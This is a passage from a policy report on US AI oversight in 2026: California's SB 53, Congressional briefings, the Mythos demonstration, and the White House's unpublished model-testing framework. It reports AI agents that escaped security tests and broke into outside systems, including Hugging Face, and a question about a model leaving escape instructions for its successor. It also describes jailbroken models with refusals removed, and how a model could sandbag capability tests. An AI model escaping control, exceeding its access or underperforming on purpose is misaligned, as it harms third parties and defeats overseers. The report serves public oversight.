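| Thresholds | Do not use computation alone, avoid general measures of company size, and keep the test up to date | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue, and yearly advice on changes | Partly against the advice |

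The law's central requirement is that each large developer write and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But developers write their own frameworks, so a developer with a vague framework has fewer clear commitments to violate than one with a strict framework.

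Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each release, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

SB 53 differs most from the report in its treatment of outside testing. The report called such testing essential because developers cannot find every risk in their own products. It also noted that many companies' terms of service let them ban or sue researchers who test a model without permission, and it recommended a legal "safe harbor" for this research. SB 53 does not provide one, and a developer that uses no outside assessors can comply with the law by saying so. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some systems.

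Whistleblower protection also narrowed before the bill became law. The July version covered contractors, but the final law gives its special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties can still report a breach of the law under California's general rules, but SB 53 does not protect that engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the change to late amendments.

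Politics explains much of this. The technology industry lobbied against the bill, and legislators traded away provisions on safety and liability, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener also needed the signature of the governor, who had vetoed his previous attempt. The remaining duties were comparatively easy for the biggest companies to accept because, as the legislature found, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

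The report was only one reason the law passed. Legislators had passed SB 1047 without it. Its main effect was probably on Newsom, who had asked for evidence, had chosen the people who supplied it, and would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on their advice. No president had a similar stake in the Senate roadmap or the House task force. California's Democrats also held the governorship and both chambers, and the state Senate has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. It had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

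### A worked example of the compute threshold

SB 53 draws the line for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, as Biden's revoked executive order did. Developers can estimate the total from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable settings inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model processes in training. The usual rule of thumb is:

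training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Only "active" parameters count because some models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, so the law covers it. Slightly fewer parameters or tokens could bring the estimate below the law's threshold.

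| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.96 × 10^26 | No |
| 900 billion | 18 trillion | 0.97 × 10^26 | No |
| 900 billion | 18 trillion, plus 5% more computation in later training | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

A model with 1 trillion active parameters reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion training tokens, so a developer could stay under it by using a sixth less data. Cutting both parameters and data by a tenth has the same effect, and few users would notice the difference in quality. The model in the last row crosses the threshold again because SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training done after a model's first long run.

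Computation is an even poorer guide to what models can do when their designs differ. A model with 5 trillion parameters, of which only 500 billion are active for each token, would use 0.6 × 10^26 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens and fall well below the threshold. Better training methods let a newer model match an older one with less computation. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, and operations after training do not count. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, and the statute does not mention the computation that produced those answers.

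Bommasani and colleagues knew most of this and still saw some merit in measuring computation. A developer can calculate it before training, experts largely agree on how to do so, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. Test results reflect the actual danger more closely, but they come only after training, and experts do not agree on which tests to trust. They therefore thought that if governments used computation at all, it worked best as a simple first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

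SB 53's second filter is revenue, which measures what a company can afford rather than what its model can do. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had warned that general measures of company size could miss small firms with powerful models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The report did accept small-business exemptions meant to protect start-ups, and legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it would miss dangerous small models, therefore also applies to the law he signed. Misclassifying a model has lighter consequences for developers under SB 53, though, because a model that is wrongly covered brings paperwork instead of liability for harm.

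From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The report proposed nearly the same criteria. But only the legislature can change the definitions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) saw this as a reason not to copy the law nationally. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress passes fewer, so an outdated number in a federal statute could stay there for a long time.

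### The first year

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data. The incident was close to what the drafters of SB 53 had feared, yet the state said it fell below the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho.

Under the law, a model's escape from control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer also counts if it materially raises the catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

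The report is partly responsible, because it advised the state to start with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials. But it also recommended that officials review the definition often, and suggested giving agencies the power to widen it. Legislators followed only the first part of this advice. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

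Nobody outside the government can yet say how well incident reporting has worked. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

The public dispute over compliance with SB 53 has concerned OpenAI's safety framework. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation in Fortune. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the alleged failure may be a violation of the law and not only a broken promise.

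Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, after the hack. He then subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack. Prosecutors can use a subpoena to demand far more than an incident report contains, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

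### A second report, and laws in two other states

Newsom responded to the incidents by commissioning more advice. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his September 2026 order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. He had also recently signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that technology trade associations had opposed the first law.

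The new report came out on 18 November. A state agency wrote it with advice from four experts, among them Gillian Hadfield, who had reviewed the 2025 draft. It recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and widen incident reporting. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law, but they go well beyond the 2025 report. The shutdown power resembles the off switch in SB 1047.

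Newsom moved this far only after about two years and several real incidents. The disclosures that SB 53 requires may have helped, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the event that most changed the debate.

The Future of Privacy Forum's paper *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm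 Morrison Foerster. California had dropped a compulsory outside check of this kind from its own bill.

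## AI companies' private briefings and demonstrations in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came to Capitol Hill to describe systems that the public could not yet use and, at least once, to run one in front of a committee. This gave members of Congress a closer look at the models than California's experts had, since those experts worked largely from documents that developers had published. The sessions were private, so reporters relied on later accounts from aides, company spokespeople and members.

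### The House Homeland Security Committee's sessions

The House Homeland Security Committee oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and services such as electricity and water. It therefore has reason to care about models that can find security flaws. In November 2025 its leaders asked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to testify about a Chinese espionage campaign that relied on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025). The committee also met companies privately in 2026. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took part in one session in March, and the chairman, New York Republican Andrew Garbarino, hosted roundtables with technology executives.

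The House Homeland Security Committee's first big demonstration that spring came from researchers at a counterterrorism centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security, rather than from an AI developer. The committee invited all House members to the closed session on 22 April. The researchers brought "abliterated" models, whose mechanism for refusing requests has been disabled, and let members put their own questions to them. Garbarino asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress, and it answered in under three seconds, according to a Politico article reprinted in the committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models also told members how to make a nuclear bomb.

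Members saw the models answer but could not tell whether the answers would work. A reply about nuclear weapons may be wrong, or contain no more than an encyclopedia does. GAO's covert test of chatbots, which was already under way, was stronger on this point because its investigators checked the plans they obtained. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so members could not tell how close any model was to the frontier. August Pfluger, who had asked GAO the month before to review terrorists' use of AI, called the session "very scary". Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said Congress was "light years behind".

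The next day OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the committee's staff separately on new models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic had withheld its model, Mythos Preview, from general release because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for its model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The companies discussed what such models meant for critical infrastructure, and the sessions also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week. Garbarino said such meetings helped make sure "Congress is asking the right questions."

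An aide told Axios that the two staff briefings were classified. CyberScoop later described a recent session with both companies only as closed. If the briefings were classified, the aides could not ask outside experts to check what they had heard.

On 13 May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee's members. Logan Graham, from the team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, led the session with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy. An aide who attended said members watched Mythos identify software vulnerabilities and reason through them. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, three of the members with most responsibility for the subject missed the session: Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat; Ogles; and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee. Ramirez's staff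 were to brief her afterwards.

Members asked about keeping advanced chips from China, safeguards for powerful models, and the risks to water systems and local governments that cannot afford much security. They also asked which agencies were using Mythos. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had access, while CISA reportedly lacked full access. This may have been the most useful information for a committee that oversees CISA, though members could have learned it without a demonstration.

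The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models to find and fix flaws before an enemy found them. That may be right, but it was also the conclusion that suited Anthropic best. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted pressure to let the military use its Claude models in ways it opposed, and the two were in a legal dispute. Members asked whether the dispute was affecting other agencies' use of Anthropic's models, but they were hearing about it from Anthropic, one of the parties.

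Two requests followed. Committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, and Ogles said he planned a subcommittee hearing related to Mythos.

### What a live demonstration can establish

Members of Congress who watch a model find a real flaw have good evidence that it can find flaws, without having to trust a test score or know how it was calculated.

A demonstration is much less informative about how often the model succeeds, because the company picks the task. Suppose a model can solve 30 out of 100 practice problems. A presenter who knows which 30 it can solve could show five of them, and the model would succeed every time. If the committee drew five problems at random, the model would solve all five only about once in 500 draws.

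Safeguards are even harder to judge, because a rare failure can matter a lot. Let *p* be the chance that a model complies with a forbidden request on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to a demonstration with ten attempts and to a user who makes a thousand.

| Chance of failure per attempt | Chance that ten attempts show no failure | Chance that a user succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
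|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 10% |

If safeguards fail 1% of the time, nine out of ten committees would see a flawless demonstration, even though a persistent user could almost certainly defeat those safeguards. Ten refusals in a row cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The risk is probably greater than the table suggests, because attackers change their wording and learn from each refusal.

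Members also need to know whether an older model, or a free tool that security specialists already use, might find the same flaw. They need to know how much help the model had, since company staff may have spent days preparing the task or given the model only a sentence of instruction. A demonstration can also understate what a model can do, because a company worried about regulation or about frightening its audience can show something mild.

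A committee could learn more from a demonstration of the same length by asking an outside specialist to choose the task from a set the company has not seen. It could ask how many times the model failed as well as succeeded, and ask to see the same task run on a model that anyone can already buy. It should also ask which safeguards were on. The researchers on 22 April did part of this when they let members type their own questions. A committee can make these requests without a subpoena, but the company can refuse.

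### Altman's July meetings

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest of these incidents happened in April.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due in Washington between the two announcements to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models, including their effect on work, rather than to explain the hack. His head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described the plan on 21 July, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner would also host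 Altman that week, along with Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda.

On 29 July Altman met Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. He told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with senators but that it was not the focus of the day's meetings (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). He did not say what he had told them. A meeting like this protects senators even less than a closed committee briefing does, because no colleague from the other party is there to ask a harder question or give a different account of the answer. Senators later heard from an outside investigator of the incident.

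### The letters from House Democrats

On 10 August, House Democrats sent written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, with a deadline of 24 August. The letters had 51 signatories, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the 23 questions to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

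The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the letter to Anthropic, which contains 17 questions, many with several parts. The letter requested a timeline of each incident and the public release of the logs. It asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, how many of those cases Anthropic had disclosed to anyone, and what the company still did not know. The signatories included Ramirez, who had missed the Mythos demonstration, and Bill Foster, the physicist who served on the House task force.

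One question in the members' letter was unusually technical. Anthropic had classed the incidents as operational failures rather than failures of alignment (the effort to make a model's aims match its developer's), saying the models had believed the internet access was simulated. The members pointed out that the published evidence for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. They cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had checked by any other method. A letter gives members time to frame a question like this and executives time to answer it, which few could do in a five-minute exchange in person.

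In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which also covered a fourth incident, and judged the behaviour misaligned after all. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

At least one of the break-ins had already happened when Anthropic demonstrated Mythos on 13 May, but the House Democrats said the incidents took place without the company's knowledge. If so, even a candid briefer could not have told the committee about them. Congress therefore has to ask what a company monitors as well as what it has seen.

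A letter has no legal force, however. Democrats were in the minority, and Stanciuc noted that they depended on Speaker Mike Johnson to get the chief executives under oath. Unlike the July meetings, the letter lets readers see which questions the companies faced.

The House Oversight Committee took up the hacks at a public hearing on 2 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The witnesses disagreed, and hearing their arguments in July would have helped members. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted compulsory tests for dangerous hacking abilities, incident reports and access for independent evaluators, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, objected to calling the models "rogue", because people had designed the test environments, issued the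 credentials and supervised the runs. He thought existing law could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care.

Republican Eric Burlison of Missouri also wanted to know where existing laws fell short before he considered new ones, and mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law fits these cases poorly because a prosecutor has to show that someone specifically intended to gain access without authorization, and in many of the reported incidents no person had asked the agent to break in. Democrats on the committee promised investigations starting in January. Maxwell Frost of Florida said companies that build models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems they run them on.

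### Advice from an interested party

Altman had been in Washington in June as well, when he asked Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department and for more government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked lawmakers to reject any requirement that developers get federal approval before releasing a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

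President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test models for up to 30 days before release. The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, wrote that OpenAI had supported the order and worked on it with the White House. Altman was therefore asking Congress to fund an arrangement his company had helped to shape and to keep it voluntary.

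His advice may still be sound. The government cannot run an approval system without people who can test the models, and an agency that lacked them would either delay every release or approve every one. Lehane argued in July that security specialists need prompt access to the best models to defend their systems. But Congress can provide both skilled testers and a legal requirement, and without the requirement, testers who find something alarming can only ask the company to wait.

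Companies sometimes did as the government asked. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI made significant changes to its GPT-5.6 models at officials' request before releasing them. In the same period, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to disable two models temporarily. OpenAI could see that refusing might hurt its business, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how companies would behave if officials could only make requests.

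The summer's incidents complicate the argument for both sides because they happened during tests, and a rule that required approval only before public release would not necessarily have prevented them. Members who heard Altman's case in June were weighing two ways to check a finished product, but within two months they had learned that a model could do damage while its developer was still testing it.

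### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spend and the subjects they lobby on. Anthropic (2026) reported lobbying expenses of $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026. The other first-quarter figures below come from Fortune (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

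| Company | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.02 million | $1.20 million |
| Meta | About $8.0 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta was still far ahead in the third quarter, when it spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter. This implies a second-quarter total of about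 $6.1 million, but Stan's company figures add up to $4.4 million. The group evidently counts more than Stan does, so its total is not comparable with the figures in the table.

The filings also list the subjects companies lobbied on. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, the quarter of the Mythos demonstration, lists AI legislation and standards, export controls, and the Pentagon's procurement and "supply chain risk" policy among its subjects. The company's lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. OpenAI's first-quarter subjects included copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Neither list shows which members a company met or what it told them.

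Three of the seven lobbyists listed in Anthropic's first-quarter filing were new. All three had worked for Congress, one of them until that January, and people with that background know which aide is writing which bill.

Not all of this money is spent opposing regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the group noted that some companies favour more oversight. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to an organisation backing candidates who support AI safety rules, while a rival political fund planned to spend $125 million on candidates who prefer lighter rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Companies that ask for rules also have an interest in which rules Congress chooses.

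### Why Congress still needs to hear from them

Despite these drawbacks, members who refused company briefings would know less. A developer decides who may run an unreleased model, so in April 2026 a committee could not simply buy a subscription to Mythos. Waiting for independent studies would have taken months that hospitals and water companies could have used to prepare. In a private session, a company can also discuss unfixed weaknesses that it would be reckless to describe in public. When two competitors brief the same aides separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the aides can notice where the accounts differ.

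Congress also gets some briefings on frontier models from government agencies. Warner told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had briefed him and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, on Mythos. The NSA had access to the model and was not selling it. The agency may have had its own reasons to praise a useful tool, but they differed from Anthropic's, which makes agreement between the two more informative. The House Homeland Security Committee would naturally ask CISA for a second opinion, but CISA reportedly lacked full access. A member who wanted better evidence about the next model could have started by getting CISA's engineers access to Mythos.

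Public hearings without the developers, by contrast, lack witnesses who can describe the companies' own tests. The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on frontier AI and encryption for 10 December. The committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, who come from two security companies, an industry coalition and the AI Now Institute. They can tell members what an attack on a power plant would involve and how ready its operators are. To get sworn testimony about what an unreleased model did in its latest test, members will need a witness from the company that ran the test.

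## The unpublished testing framework and the request for a classified briefing

Apart from the developers, federal officials are best placed to tell Congress about unreleased models. By the summer of 2026, federal testers had examined several, and the White House had worked out a procedure for examining more, which it showed to the developers but did not publish. Members of both parties spent much of the year asking the administration how it judged these models and what it did when one looked dangerous.

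### How officials got ahead of Congress

The government's main civilian AI testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Trump, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reported that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Testers with this kind of access can choose their own tasks and repeat them, which a committee watching a company's demonstration usually cannot do.

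Anthropic's Mythos made the White House more interested in such tests. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* argues that the model's limited release in April, along with OpenAI's announcement of a rival system, effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI. In a May letter published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, praised officials' handling of the new threats and urged them to take a focused approach to the risks.

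Trump was due to sign an executive order that month but postponed it, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly objected to the order, and OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). One issue was how long the government could examine a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, the lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allowed 30 days.

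### What the order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

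The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies.

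The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though press reports often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, officials could have it from about 1 September. The officials would finish their review before the partners had a chance to find problems.

The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but gave useful advice on making a pathogen could fall below the threshold, although CAISI might still test it under a separate agreement. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

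The order does not mention Congress or require agencies to send committees the threshold, the test results or the number of companies taking part. Developers have only a weak claim to the results, because officials share them "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order sets no deadline for an answer, and that a company would find it hard to contest a decision based on classified tests.

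Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration was redoing work it had dismantled. In *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), he said the order repeated proposals from Biden's 2023 order and from the intelligence bills his committee passed in each of the previous three years. If he was right, some senators already understood the idea well. They still were not legally entitled to the results, because the administration had adopted the idea by executive order.

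### What outsiders know of the framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited in Gioino (2026), *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. The White House said it was consulting "many more" companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, as well as those three, among the companies that would know the details. Developers have to be involved in designing a voluntary scheme, since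 they can refuse to join it. But nobody outside the process can see which edits Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for, or whether the government accepted them.

The little that is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from leaks. People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The national security criterion may make the framework broader than the order's hacking benchmarks, but nobody can tell without the text.

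The framework leaves out open models. One practical reason is that many of their developers are Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to hand a model to the NSA. But the risk from an open model is harder to undo, because its developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. With a closed model, the company can withdraw it or tighten its filters after a bad test result. The leaked definition would not cover an open model that hacked as well as Mythos, even if an American developer released it.

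Outsiders also do not know what happens when testers find something alarming. The order gives officials no power to stop a release, but on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to force two models offline.

### Reasons for keeping it private

The administration has said little about why it kept the framework private. According to The Next Web, an official told reporters that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone", which suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons. Officials had told companies they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI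 models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

There are good reasons to keep some of the testing framework secret. A foreign intelligence service that saw the NSA's benchmarks could learn which attacks the agency worries about most. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them, and so stay below the threshold without making the model any safer. Companies will also share more about unreleased products if they trust the government to keep that information secret.

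These reasons apply to the test questions and results, but they are much weaker for the procedure, which includes who makes a decision, how long it takes, whether a company can appeal and how officials choose trusted partners. The order already makes part of the procedure public, and at least six large companies can know the rest, so withholding it from the senators who would have to write a testing law protects very little.

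People who disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had supported the moratorium on state laws, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor reported concern in the industry that smaller companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

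The main drawback for Congress is that it cannot learn from the trial. A voluntary scheme could show whether 30 days is long enough, how often companies hand over models late, and whether government testers find dangers that the developers missed. If a proper test of a new model usually took 45 days, for example, the sponsors of a bill that copied the order's 30-day limit would have no way of knowing that the limit was too short.

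Congress can still write a testing law without seeing the framework. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft bill two months before officials finished the framework. But a committee that hasn't read it may duplicate a procedure that works or preserve one that doesn't. According to Nolan, Trahan argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

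### The lawsuit for the documents

In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Complaint* (2026) names as defendants the White House cyber and science offices, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls.

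The two sides reached an agreement that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to provide key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The law's exemptions for classified or commercial information do not determine what Congress may see, because the law states that it gives no authority to withhold information from Congress. The executive branch has long read that provision as covering committees acting officially, not individual members, so a senator who writes alone may get no more than a member of the public would.

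### CAISSI's independence

CAISI matters to Congress because it used to publish its findings. For example, it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported security weaknesses in them. Any member of Congress could quote those results in a speech, and researchers could criticise the methods.

In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISSI. On 26 June Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the centre had to stop publishing its findings. His letter (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked the administration to let CAISSI continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's evaluations of Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. This is a useful reply to the claim that publishing test results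 helps America's rivals, since some of the results warned Americans about those rivals' models.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, was filling in. CAISSI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

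The same story reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press attributed this to two former government officials, whom it did not name because they feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, which has a small budget.

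The story does not describe the White House changing any test result. But an informal arrangement leaves few documents for a committee to request, and because no reports are published, an outsider could not detect a change. A director who testified to Congress about a dangerous model would also be testifying about work the president's staff had overseen.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

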